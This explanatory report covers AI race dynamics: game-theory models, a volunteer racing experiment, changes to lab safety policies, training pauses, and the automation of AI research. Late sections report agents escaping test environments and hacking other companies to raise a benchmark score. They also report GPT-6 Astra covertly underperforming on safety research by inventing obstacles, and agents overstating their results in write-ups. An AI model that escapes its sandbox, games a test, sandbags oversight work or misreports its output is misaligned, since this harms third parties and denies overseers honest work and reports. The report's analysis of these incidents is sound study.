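This is a prisoner's dilemma in which waiting is the dominant strategy. If B releases now, A can wait, then enter with 45 percent of the market if the product proves safe, or stay out if it doesn't. Both companies reason this way, so neither releases first, although both would earn more if they released together.

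Better tests make waiting more attractive, but they also reduce what a company can learn from its rival, so in the model they can make a race to the bottom either more or less likely. As the chance of harm rises, the companies go from releasing too early to waiting too long, until the risk is so high that they would wait even if they decided together.

The companies in the table wait longer than is best for their own profit, but not necessarily longer than is best for society. Choi and colleagues find that both companies should wait if an unsafe product would do enormous harm to outsiders and the two periods matter about equally. Their model assumes that everyone survives the first failure and can learn from it. So waiting for a rival to go first may restrain the release of a product that could give bad medical advice, but it offers little protection from a disaster that ends the industry.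 The model also treats each product's safety as fixed, so it does not cover companies that could spend more to make their products safer.

### When it helps to know what rivals are doing

Hidden progress makes it harder for developers to slow down, yet in Armstrong's model teams can take more risks when they know one another's capabilities. How much a small lead matters partly explains this. Nicholas Emery-Xu, Andrew Park and Robert Trager vary that factor in their 2024 paper, *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*.

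The *decisiveness* of the race, m, determines how much a lead in performance raises a state's chance of winning. Performance is skill minus safety, as in Armstrong's model, and a state with a lead of Δ wins with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−mΔ)). A lead of 0.1 gives a 55 percent chance of winning if m is 2, 65 percent if m is 6 and 88 percent if m is 20.

When information about capabilities is public, rivals race less hard if they turn out to be far apart and harder if they turn out to be close. Between bitter rivals, public information raises the overall risk in very decisive races and lowers it in less decisive ones. In the main example, it is riskier than private information only if m is above about 6.

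Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with Cold War history. In the late 1950s, Soviet leaders boasted about their long-range missiles, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own. By 1961 it had 40 missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had four, so accurate information might have prevented some of the race. Information had the opposite effect when the launch of Sputnik revealed a close contest in space and made the United States hurry. These cases fit the theory, but Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them as illustrations, so they do not test it.

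The rest of the apparent conflict comes from differences in what rivals learn and how they can respond. In the models of Armstrong and Emery-Xu, a competitor learns how capable its rival is and then chooses its level of safety once, so it cannot reward restraint or respond if the rival later speeds up. In the models of Fudenberg and Koh, a company learns whether its rival has sped up or stopped, and can change its plans. Emery-Xu and colleagues acknowledge this limit of their model, noting that information can improve outcomes when states can make agreements and respond to each other's behavior.

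Knowing a rival's position can therefore increase the pressure to race, while knowing its speed can make restraint possible. A report on a lab's unreleased models reveals both. Such reports would probably add little pressure on the leading AI companies, which already have a rough idea of each other's position, and would make it harder for any of them to speed up in secret. Revealing positions is riskier for secret government programs. If two governments discovered that they were nearly level before they had any way to respond to each other's restraint, both might cut back on safety to get ahead.

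An evaluator could also help rivals check on one another without helping them catch up, by reporting how fast a lab's capabilities are growing but not the methods behind them. But if the labs believe the effective hazard is below the lower boundary, they will race even when they can see everything their rivals do.

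## How people and AI companies behave under race pressure

In models of the race, developers work out their best strategy or at least drift toward it. Real people may do neither, so economists also have volunteers play such games for money. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired strangers online and had them play as competing technology companies.

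### A race between volunteers

In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe development and then saw each other's choice. Safe moved a player's company forward one step, while Unsafe moved it one and a half steps and earned more points immediately. The table gives the points per round, with A's first.

| | B chooses Safe | B chooses Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| **A chooses Safe** | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
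| **A chooses Unsafe** | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

The race lasted at least five rounds. After that, each round had a 20 percent chance of being the last, so the expected length was nine rounds. The player who had gone furthest won a prize of 100 points, worth £2, and tied players got half each.

Only a winner who had chosen Unsafe could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group. At 60 percent, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds had a 30 percent chance of a setback.

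The next table shows what a player could expect to earn in total by making the same choice in every round.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against a Safe rival | Safe against an Unsafe rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 |

When the maximum is 10 percent, Unsafe is the better choice whatever the rival does, and the pair gains when both choose it. At 60 and 90 percent, the game is a stag hunt because a player does best by matching the rival. It would be a prisoner's dilemma only if the maximum were between about 13 and 51 percent, and no group played that version.

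But players could also change their choice from round to round. Against someone who always chose Safe, a single Unsafe choice was enough to win the whole prize. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 60 percent, that one choice carried a risk of less than 7 percent. Players therefore had a much stronger incentive to cut safety a little than to abandon it.

### What the players did

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a platform for paid online studies, and 340 finished. The main analysis covers 2,888 choices by 338 people, whose average age was 28.5.

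| Maximum risk | Players | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Players were not safer at 90 percent than at 60 percent, although the researchers had predicted before collecting the data that they would be. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, a player's taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, also did not predict Unsafe choices.

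The researchers added the 10 percent group after seeing how the other two behaved. Its players chose Unsafe about a third of a standard deviation more often. But 69 percent of them came from South Africa, compared with 23 percent in the 60 percent group, and the difference in Unsafe choices was no longer statistically significant in a regression that controlled for nationality, age, sex and willingness to take risks.

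The other findings come from analyses that the researchers chose after their predictions had failed, so they need to be tested on new players. The clearest is that players followed their rivals. If a player had just chosen Safe and had a 50 percent chance of switching to Unsafe, an Unsafe choice by the rival raised that chance to about 65 percent. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others, which would make it look as if the players were copying each other. In a second regression that allowed for differences between pairs, the chance rose to about 57 percent, and the effect was just short of statistical significance.

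The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is less certain. The main regression implies that it depended on what the two players did in the previous round.

| Previous round | Change in the odds of choosing Unsafe for each step ahead |
|---|---|
| Both Safe | −26% |
| Player Safe, rival Unsafe | −7% |
| Player Unsafe, rival Safe | +19% |
| Both Unsafe | +23% |

After both players had chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe than the one who was ahead, as the title suggests. This result is barely significant, and is no longer significant if the regression leaves out each player's first choice. When the researchers estimated a single effect for all four situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to choose Unsafe. Part of the reason may be that players get ahead by choosing Unsafe, which makes it hard to separate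 the effect of their position from that of their habits.

### What the evolutionary models predicted

The experiment grew out of the theory in *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019). The paper simulated 100 players who copy whichever strategies earn more, with occasional mistakes, rather than calculate the best one. Some always develop safely, some never do, and some start safely and then repeat their rival's last move.

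An unsafe player in this model moves s times as fast as a safe one and loses everything with probability p. When the prize is large and close, nearly all that matters is who wins it and how soon. Two unsafe players share it s times as quickly as two safe ones, so the pair does better by being safe only if (1 − p) × s is less than 1, which means

p > 1 − 1/s

Safe play needs a higher risk than this to spread by itself. Suppose a player is equally likely to meet a safe rival or an unsafe one. A safe player gets half the prize from the first and nothing from the second, while an unsafe player gets all of it from the first and half from the second. The unsafe player therefore wins three times as much, s times as fast, and safe play spreads only if

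p > 1 − 1/(3s)

If s is 1.5, as in the experiment, the two thresholds are 33 and 78 percent. Above 78 percent, players choose to play safe without any regulation. Between 33 and 78 percent, they would all earn more by playing safe, but unsafe play spreads anyway. Below 33 percent, unsafe play spreads and leaves the players better off, so Han and colleagues warn that regulation could do harm in that range, though they do not count harm to outsiders.

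The experiment's payoffs differ slightly from the model's, which moves the thresholds to about 13 and 66 percent, but each of the three groups still falls in a different zone. The theory therefore predicts mostly Unsafe choices at 10 and 60 percent and mostly Safe ones at 90 percent, but the players behaved the same way at 60 and 90 percent.

Fernández Domingos and Han responded with a new model that adds a strategy of playing Unsafe first and then copying the rival. The model matches the data best when players switch strategies at random fairly often and respond only weakly to what others earn. With a stronger response, it predicts almost constant Unsafe play up to a maximum risk of about 60 percent and almost none above that, but real players were much less sensitive to the risk.

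At 90 percent, the new model also oddly rewards falling behind. A player who starts with Safe and then copies an Unsafe rival stays half a step behind, loses the race and keeps about 17 points for certain, whereas matching the rival from the start is worth only 6.8. Coming second would not protect the loser in a race toward a catastrophe.

The length of the race also matters. In the 2019 model, when the final prize is far away, income from each round counts for more and safe strategies do better, provided the risk of a setback or of getting caught is high enough. Developers who expect steady sales for decades may therefore be more careful than those who expect to reach AGI in two years.

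### What a game can say about companies

The experiment shows that many people will take a large personal risk in a race even for a few pounds. It also gives some support to the models in which restraint depends on what rivals do. But it cannot measure the effect of competition, because every player had a rival. A group of players who each developed alone for the same payments would have shown how much of the Unsafe play came from the race and how much from the extra points.

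Choosing Unsafe in the game also put only the player's own earnings at risk, whereas the argument about under-investment in safety depends on harm to others. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (2020) makes the same assumption, describing the risk from AI races as falling more on individual developers or users than on everyone together. People might be more careful when their choice could also harm a stranger, or less careful because they would bear only part of the loss.

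Companies also differ from volunteers in a 20-minute experiment. A company has a board, lawyers and employees who can object or quit, and it has a long-term reputation to protect. Its executives know far more about the risks than the players did, and they gain far more from winning. The experiment can suggest what to look for in companies' conduct, such as whether they match their rivals, but it cannot predict how often they will cut safety.

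### Safety rules that depend on rivals

Some developers have written such matching into their safety policies. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its Preparedness Framework, which sets out its safeguards against severe harm. Under the new version, OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it did not meaningfully increase the risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

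Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, a brief from the research institute GovAI, finds similar provisions at other companies and explains the reasoning behind them, which is that if people can already get dangerous help from a rival's poorly protected model, a second such model adds little to the danger.

The clause explicitly permits OpenAI to relax its safeguards in response to competition. The stated reason is that a safeguard protects the public less once the same help is available elsewhere, not that OpenAI might lose customers. That reasoning holds for any one company, but five companies could each conclude that their own safeguards no longer mattered, even though together they could still make dangerous help much harder to find. The clause is not evidence that OpenAI has relaxed its safeguards.

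Anthropic made a larger change. In 2023 it had committed not to train or release a model without adequate safeguards, whatever its rivals did. On February 24, 2026, a new version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced this with narrower commitments. Anthropic will delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead and cannot yet make a strong argument that the catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has strong evidence that all its competitors are containing the risk better than it is. The policy does not commit Anthropic to any delay if its rivals are close behind and careless, which is the main concern in the racing models.

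Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It adds that this had not yet happened. An executive quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead."

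When it announced the policy, Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons that had less to do with rivals. Its tests were often too inconclusive to show whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, and the American government had become less interested in regulation. Some of the promised safeguards might also be impossible for one company. Anthropic cites a study by RAND, a research organization, which found that security against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible."

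These reasons are plausible, but competition is still part of the explanation. A developer with no rivals could have kept the old promise by waiting until the safeguards existed. Anthropic would have fallen behind its rivals if it had waited, so the technical difficulty became a reason to drop the promise.

Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), argues that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on, and that this makes future coordination between labs harder. That loss of trust matters if the race is a stag hunt, in which each lab gains from cooperating only if the others cooperate too. GovAI, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, is more favorable, because it prefers honesty about constraints to promises that a company won't keep. But it worries that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

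On April 2, Anthropic added that it might also pause in other circumstances, and would "strongly consider" doing so to make its models safer. The July version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* keeps this statement and the clauses about competitors. The company also plans a separate framework on the speed of research, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

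Companies can also match a rival's caution. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's first policy in 2023. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes one way this happens. When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why, and he reports that those companies then become much more interested in the practice. His account is not neutral, but labs do compete for employees as well as customers, and some employees care about safety.

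### Less time for testing

Evidence that developers have shortened their tests is thinner than evidence about their policies. In 2025, The Decoder mentioned reports that OpenAI had cut its safety reviews considerably since GPT-4. *OpenAI slows model training to bolster security after Hugging Face hack*, an August 2026 Reuters story in Business Standard, also reports that OpenAI greatly sped up its vetting of new models as competition grew.

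A shorter review can be as thorough as a longer one, because automated tests can do in hours what used to take people weeks, and OpenAI's framework relies partly on such tests. But Reuters also reported that before the summer of 2026, OpenAI often ran several evaluations at once, at high speed, and that employees struggled to keep up with the data. This suggests that the tests were producing results faster than employees could check them, though it doesn't prove that pressure from rivals was the cause.

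Anthropic has recorded two changes to its own policy. In October 2024 it extended the interval between full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter interval had led its teams to test often instead of well. In May 2025 it excluded some company insiders from the list of attackers its security standard had to stop. It explained that the main danger from biological weapons came from many people using an unguarded model, and that a few employees able to steal one did not change the risk much. Both reasons make sense, and Anthropic mentioned rivals in neither. But it narrowed the standard in the same month it first applied the standard to a model, when meeting a broader one might have delayed the release. Outsiders cannot tell whether the possible delay influenced the decision.

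Companies react when a rival pulls ahead. Tech Times' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Takes Subtle Shots at OpenAI, Google* (2025) reports that OpenAI declared a "code red" after Google launched Gemini 3. OpenAI's reaction resembles that of the players who sped up when they fell behind, but the article does not say whether OpenAI did less safety work as a result.

### Pauses and delayed releases

Developers have also accepted delays for safety. On July 21, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents had escaped from their test environment and broken into the systems of other companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to get a better score on a cybersecurity test. Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios.

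On August 18, OpenAI said it had stopped some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, while it improved its security. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that the largest planned training run was still on hold. Another reason for the delay was early evidence that the next model, Astra, might have reached the critical level of hacking ability in OpenAI's framework.

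OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing power as the models being monitored. With a fixed supply of chips, the company could therefore run those models about 17 percent less. Mia Glaese, its head of research, said the company was committed to higher safety standards "even when doing so affects the pace of our internal development."

Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, reports that agents escaped again in September despite the improvements, and that OpenAI stopped training again. The company said it would restart only with additional safeguards and expected to "hit pause" again, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses AI training, launches ‘extensive’ review after multiple rogue agent incidents*. On September 28, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new version of Astra after its own researchers raised concerns.

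OpenAI therefore accepted a real disadvantage for the sake of safety while its rivals kept working, which a simple reading of the prisoner's dilemma would not predict. But the racing argument applies to rare and catastrophic harms, and this was not one. The victims knew who was responsible, and another break-in could have brought lawsuits, new laws and the loss of customers. The pauses also came after the harm, so they are evidence that OpenAI will stop when something goes wrong, but not that it had spent enough on prevention.

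OpenAI's rivals may not have gained much from its pauses either. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists similar break-ins by models from Anthropic, Meta and Google, which the companies disclosed between July and September. The heads of several labs were also calling for a general slowdown by then, so OpenAI had less reason to fear that it would be pausing alone.

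Anthropic has held models back when there was no such incident. In April 2026 it kept its Mythos model from the public after finding that the model could discover and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. On November 30 it announced that it had delayed the start of training for its next model from November to January. It was using the extra six weeks to move technical staff to safety and security work and to protect its models better against theft. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* adds that the company paused the general release of new frontier models and will wait 14 days before using a newly trained model for research on its successors.

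Amodei called the delays costly and said that no particular safety problem had caused them. The delays are the best example of a developer slowing down by choice, although Anthropic's circumstances made it easier. The company had plenty of cash after its share sale. It was also asking Congress to limit every developer, and that request is more convincing if Anthropic has already accepted some limits itself. Six weeks is a sizable part of a four-month lead, but far less than the years of delay that Gan's common rule would require.

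### The missing comparison

Nobody has observed the same company with and without rivals. Without competitors, OpenAI might have tested its models for longer, or hurried anyway to please its investors. Anthropic might have kept its promise to pause, or found that its thresholds were too vague to use. Comparing labs with each other doesn't show what competition changed, because they all have competitors. Comparing a lab with its own past doesn't either, because its models, the law and public opinion have changed along with the competition.

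The nearest substitute would be a record of how long each developer tests a model after training and before release. If developers regularly spent less time testing in the weeks after a rival's launch than they did on equally developed models when no rival had launched anything, competition would be the likely cause. Developers have these dates but rarely publish them. Even with a complete record, researchers could only compare the effect of a close rival with that of a more distant one, since every frontier developer today has rivals.

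## How the race pushes AI companies to automate their own research

AI companies increasingly use their own models to build the next ones. The models write code for experiments, monitor training runs and look for bugs. This could become a feedback loop where each model speeds up work on its successor, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Competition gives every lab a reason to start the loop early, and a strong loop would make a lead more valuable.

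### How a small lead can grow

A lab can use a new model for research months before selling it. Agents then do more of the coding and testing, so researchers try more ideas each month. Some of those ideas work, and the next model arrives sooner.

Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose the first model takes 12 months to develop, and each new model makes research 1.5 times as fast. The table shows how many months each model takes.

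| Model | Next model no harder | Each 1.5 times as hard | Each 1.8 times as hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 | 12 | 12 |
| Second | 8 | 12 | 14.4 |
| Third | 5.3 | 12 | 17.3 |
| Fourth | 3.6 | 12 | 20.7 |

In the fast case, a rival that stays exactly four months behind still faces a growing gap, because four months is a third of the time needed to develop the first model but more than the time needed for the fourth. In the slow case, the same lead shrinks to about a fifth of a model's development time. The lead can also grow in months if the better model earns more money and the leader spends it on computing power.

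This means a lab that waits falls behind rivals that don't. Suppose agents double a lab's pace, and one lab spends four months checking that they are reliable while its rival uses them immediately. In that time the rival does work that would have taken eight months without agents, while the careful lab does four months' worth. Once the careful lab starts using agents, it needs two more months to get to where its rival was when the checking ended.

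On September 6, 2026, OpenAI published *Research acceleration*, which described how agents were speeding up its research and set a goal of building an automated AI researcher by March 2028. On the same day, its chief scientist wrote that no lab had solved alignment well enough to keep scaling at full speed, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*. He called for a voluntary slowdown and mandatory safety rules, as Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*. A company that wants a common limit but expects its rivals to continue would behave in much this way.

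### What could make the loop fade

Researchers need chips to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

If a lab doubles its labor, counting the work of both people and AI agents, but has no more compute for experiments, progress speeds up by only 46 percent. With ten times the labor and the same compute, progress is about 3.5 times as fast. Agents also need chips to run, so when chips are scarce, running agents leaves fewer for the experiments they are meant to help with.

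Work that AI does badly can also limit the loop. Suppose a project takes ten days, eight for writing code and running experiments and two for choosing ideas and judging results. If agents do the first part ten times as fast, the project takes 2.8 days. Even if the first part took no time, the project would still take two days, so the most it could speed up is fivefold. For this reason, OpenAI expects its researchers to spend a growing share of their effort on the tasks that are hardest to automate.

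The amount of code a lab produces is therefore a poor measure of its speed. In a July note on Anthropic's researchers, METR (2026) considered possible explanations for an eightfold increase in code. AI may make coding at least 23 times as fast, but researchers soon have all the code they can use and move on to other bottlenecks. Or it may speed up coding much less, but extra code is so useful that researchers spend more of their time producing it.

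Unlike tasks that resist automation and shortages of compute, which slow the loop for the whole industry, leaks help followers keep up with the leader. They may even speed up the industry as a whole, but they give each lab less to gain by hurrying. Anthropic clearly thinks its methods would help its rivals. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) quotes co-founder Sam McCandlish as saying that publishing the causes of the company's acceleration could provide a "roadmap for others to go faster."

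### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The best outside evidence of a loop comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and held about 15 interviews. It concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

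The calculation uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast the score rose before and after October 2025, including models Anthropic had not released. The later rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) notes that other reasonable choices in the analysis gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including every developer's models gave 1.4. One possible explanation for the lower figure is that the index scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was.

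It is harder to tell how much of the acceleration AI caused. METR guesses about 80 percent, with substantial uncertainty, but is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Tadepalli objects that experiments also use compute, and that a lab with more productive researchers has good reason to give them more chips. If labor and research compute both double, progress doubles, but doubling labor alone raises it by only 46 percent. After accounting for the growth in research compute, Tadepalli puts AI's share of the acceleration below half.

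This criticism affects the explanation more than the finding that progress has sped up. If it is right, the loop also depends more on a steady supply of chips. Epoch AI found that progress across the industry had also sped up earlier, by about 90 percent in April 2024, around the time developers began training models to reason at length. Agents did little AI research then, so progress can nearly double in speed for other reasons.

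Anthropic's staff report much larger gains. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* says that users of its most capable internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive on average as they would be without AI. By Greenblatt's formula, a twelvefold increase in labor with compute held fixed would produce almost four times the progress. Staff may be overestimating their gains, or much of the extra work may add little to the next model. Staff also told METR that AI had helped mainly by assisting people and had made few fully autonomous contributions so far.

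METR saw no clear sign that compute, data or a lack of new ideas would stop further acceleration within 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more information. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz reads the findings as pointing to full recursive self-improvement in less than a year if the trend continues. That forecast assumes that AI will soon do the parts of research that people still lead. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

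### What OpenAI's agents can do alone

OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report, from November, estimates that agents completed 46 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 percent.

The averages don't show the large differences between kinds of work. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report, includes some of these differences.

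| Work | Completed by agents alone |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code to run models for users | 25% |

For its September report, OpenAI used an AI agent to classify task outcomes and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. The success rate also depends on which tasks people choose to delegate. If they learned to delegate more of the tasks that agents do well, the rate would rise even if the models did not improve, while it would understate any improvement in the models if people began delegating harder tasks.

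Use of the agents has grown quickly. At list prices, the median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day in October, up from $1,500 in September, and the heaviest-using tenth used at least $23,000. When OpenAI asked staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, the median answers were 30 percent of their team's compute or 40 percent of its people. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) describes another internal poll, in which 27 of 28 researchers preferred the latest internal model to a mid-career engineer helped by a model from 2024. These answers are hypothetical, but they suggest that a lab without such agents would struggle to keep up.

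### Whether models can invent a training method

In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), Epoch AI tested AI agents on a whole research project instead of the small tasks within one. The researchers chose a recent technique that trains a model to learn from its own earlier mistakes, then asked agents that had never seen the paper on that technique to invent a method that worked as well.

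The agents' experiments used thousands of dollars' worth of chip time. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent, and their write-ups overstated what they had done. Two newer models did better but still achieved less improvement than the human method, even with prior knowledge of the technique.

A single invention is a small sample, and the agents might have done better with a different one, but another test gave a similar result. In AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, researchers gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, with six days and thousands of dollars to answer them. The papers' authors reviewed both attempts and rejected them. The agents proposed some impressive directions but dropped them after tests on poor data, and both stopped with more than half of their AI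 budget unspent. The reviewers knew that AI had written the attempts and may have preferred their own approach, so the rejections are not a perfectly fair measure.

### How all the measurements can be true

METR measured the speed of a company in which people and agents work together. OpenAI measured performance on jobs of a few hours that people had already defined. Epoch AI asked agents to choose an idea, test it and recognize whether it worked, without help. An assistant that completes half of the small jobs can save a research team a lot of time and still be unable to invent a new method.

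OpenAI's account of its own models fits this explanation. For GPT-6 Astra, its researchers credited people with all the main ideas they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, some researchers in pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, said they had developed ideas in conversation with the company's coding agent. One of them credited the agent with key insights. One researcher had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

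The labs may also be accelerating by different amounts. OpenAI's index of its own models has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. That is only 17 percent faster than Epoch AI's index, which has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024, though the two indexes use different benchmarks and cover overlapping periods. This small difference does not contradict METR's estimate for Anthropic, but it is a reason not to assume that the whole industry has doubled its pace.

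### Anthropic's threshold for AI-accelerated progress

Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for how much AI speeds up progress. In its public risk report of August 2026, the company said that AI had sped up progress significantly, though "not yet by a factor of 2." *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less certain in a confidential version, where it put its central estimate just below two and considered it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

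On November 10, in an amended stock market filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. The policy allows it to count an acceleration that it observes or expects. Anthropic cited its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, and said it was not relying on observations of current models. This is a weaker statement than METR's conclusion that AI had probably already caused most of a doubling. But it makes sense for a safety policy to respond to a forecast. A lab needs months of benchmark scores to confirm that progress has sped up, and by then it may have trained another model.

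### Fewer chips for customers and less time to check

A lab that runs agents for its researchers cannot use the same chips to serve customers. If customers would have bought all of that capacity, the lab gives up revenue equal to the list price, which at OpenAI is about $2,400 a day for the median researcher. A lab may accept this loss if it expects to gain a lot from its next model. Large bills due soon give it more reason to serve customers, although it then risks having a weaker model to sell later.

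Labs do not readily move computing power out of research once they have put it there. In August, OpenAI restricted work on Astra because of its possible hacking ability. The number of chips used for reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59 percent in a week, but increased use by other models offset 85 percent of the decline. Restricting work on one model therefore did little to slow this kind of research overall.

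Faster research also leaves people less time to check it. By October, OpenAI's agents were doing 5.7 eight-hour days of work per researcher per day. A researcher who spent a full eight-hour day reviewing that work would have only about ten minutes for each hour of it. TechRadar reports that work agents appear to have finished can contain mistakes that take people considerable effort to correct.

As agents improve, labs are more tempted to skip these checks. Suppose a task takes a person three hours, and checking an agent's attempt takes half an hour and catches every failure. If agents succeed 46 percent of the time, the person spends an average of 2.1 hours per task, including repairs, and about a quarter of that goes to checking. If agents succeed 90 percent of the time, the average falls to 0.8 hours, and more than 60 percent of that goes to checking. A lab in a hurry would then save the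 most time by cutting checks, even though agents still fail one task in ten. Amodei has proposed that labs wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, and one argument for this is that it would give them more time for review.

### Whether safety research speeds up as much

Automation could also help safety researchers, which is one reason OpenAI gives for pursuing it. An agent that can run experiments on capabilities can also run them on alignment. Anthropic has used agents for safety research, which took up twice as large a share of compute in agent-led research as in research overall.

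AI agents do best when success is easy to verify. A capability researcher can often ask an agent to raise a benchmark score. Safety researchers have to judge more of the results themselves, because no score shows whether a model would behave well in a situation that nobody has tested.

OpenAI's November 4 report, *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks*, found a more troubling difference between how GPT-6 Astra performed on safety work and on capability work. Staff had seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during some safety research. OpenAI then gave it matched coding tasks, presented as either safety or capability research. Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the work was for safety and about 16 percent when it was for capabilities. If output rose in proportion to the number of attempts, a lab would need 60 percent more agent work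 to get as much done on safety as on capabilities.

The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap, so automated research does not have to produce one. The gap grew during Astra's reinforcement learning. OpenAI did not find the exact cause, but linked the drop to the model's ethical doubts. Safety researchers often need things that look harmful out of context, such as a model trained to evade monitoring, and OpenAI thinks openly refusing many of these tasks would arguably have been right. After a refusal, the researcher at least knows to find another way. A researcher who mistakes poor work for an honest attempt may drop a good idea, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed such work.

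People can make up for some of the difference. The documented time that OpenAI's staff spent on safety and alignment rose by 77 percent between January and September. The increase came partly from new hires and partly from researchers who moved from other work, and it accelerated after the Hugging Face break-in. But a lab cannot hire experienced safety researchers as quickly as it can start more agents.

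If safety research falls behind, companies will find it harder to slow down together. In the example from *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, safety advances at 0.4 of the full speed of capabilities, and both companies prefer pacing if racing carries a hazard of at least 0.06 a year. If automation doubled the speed of capability research but made safety research only 1.5 times as fast, profits would grow at 0.2 a year under racing and 0.06 under pacing, so both companies would prefer pacing only if the hazard reached 0.14. Even if safety research also doubled its speed, the threshold would be 0.12, because each year of racing would bring twice as much progress. Faster racing might also be more dangerous, and the companies would still choose to pace if the hazard rose by more than the profit they had to give up.

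## Why competing employers may automate too many jobs

Companies that buy AI rather than develop it can also feel pressure to automate before their rivals do. If one insurer cuts its costs by replacing claims staff, others may follow to stay competitive. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, argue that such employers can automate so much that they hurt their own profits. An employer keeps all the savings from replacing a worker, but the worker then spends less, which reduces sales for every employer in the market. This leads to over-automation, in which competing employers replace more workers than they would if they decided together.

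### How the trap works

The model has N identical employers in one industry. Each employer starts with one worker per task and chooses the share of tasks, α, to give to AI. A worker costs w per task and AI costs c, so each automated task saves s = w − c. Employers automate the easiest tasks first, and fitting AI to the next task costs kα, where k measures how quickly this cost rises.

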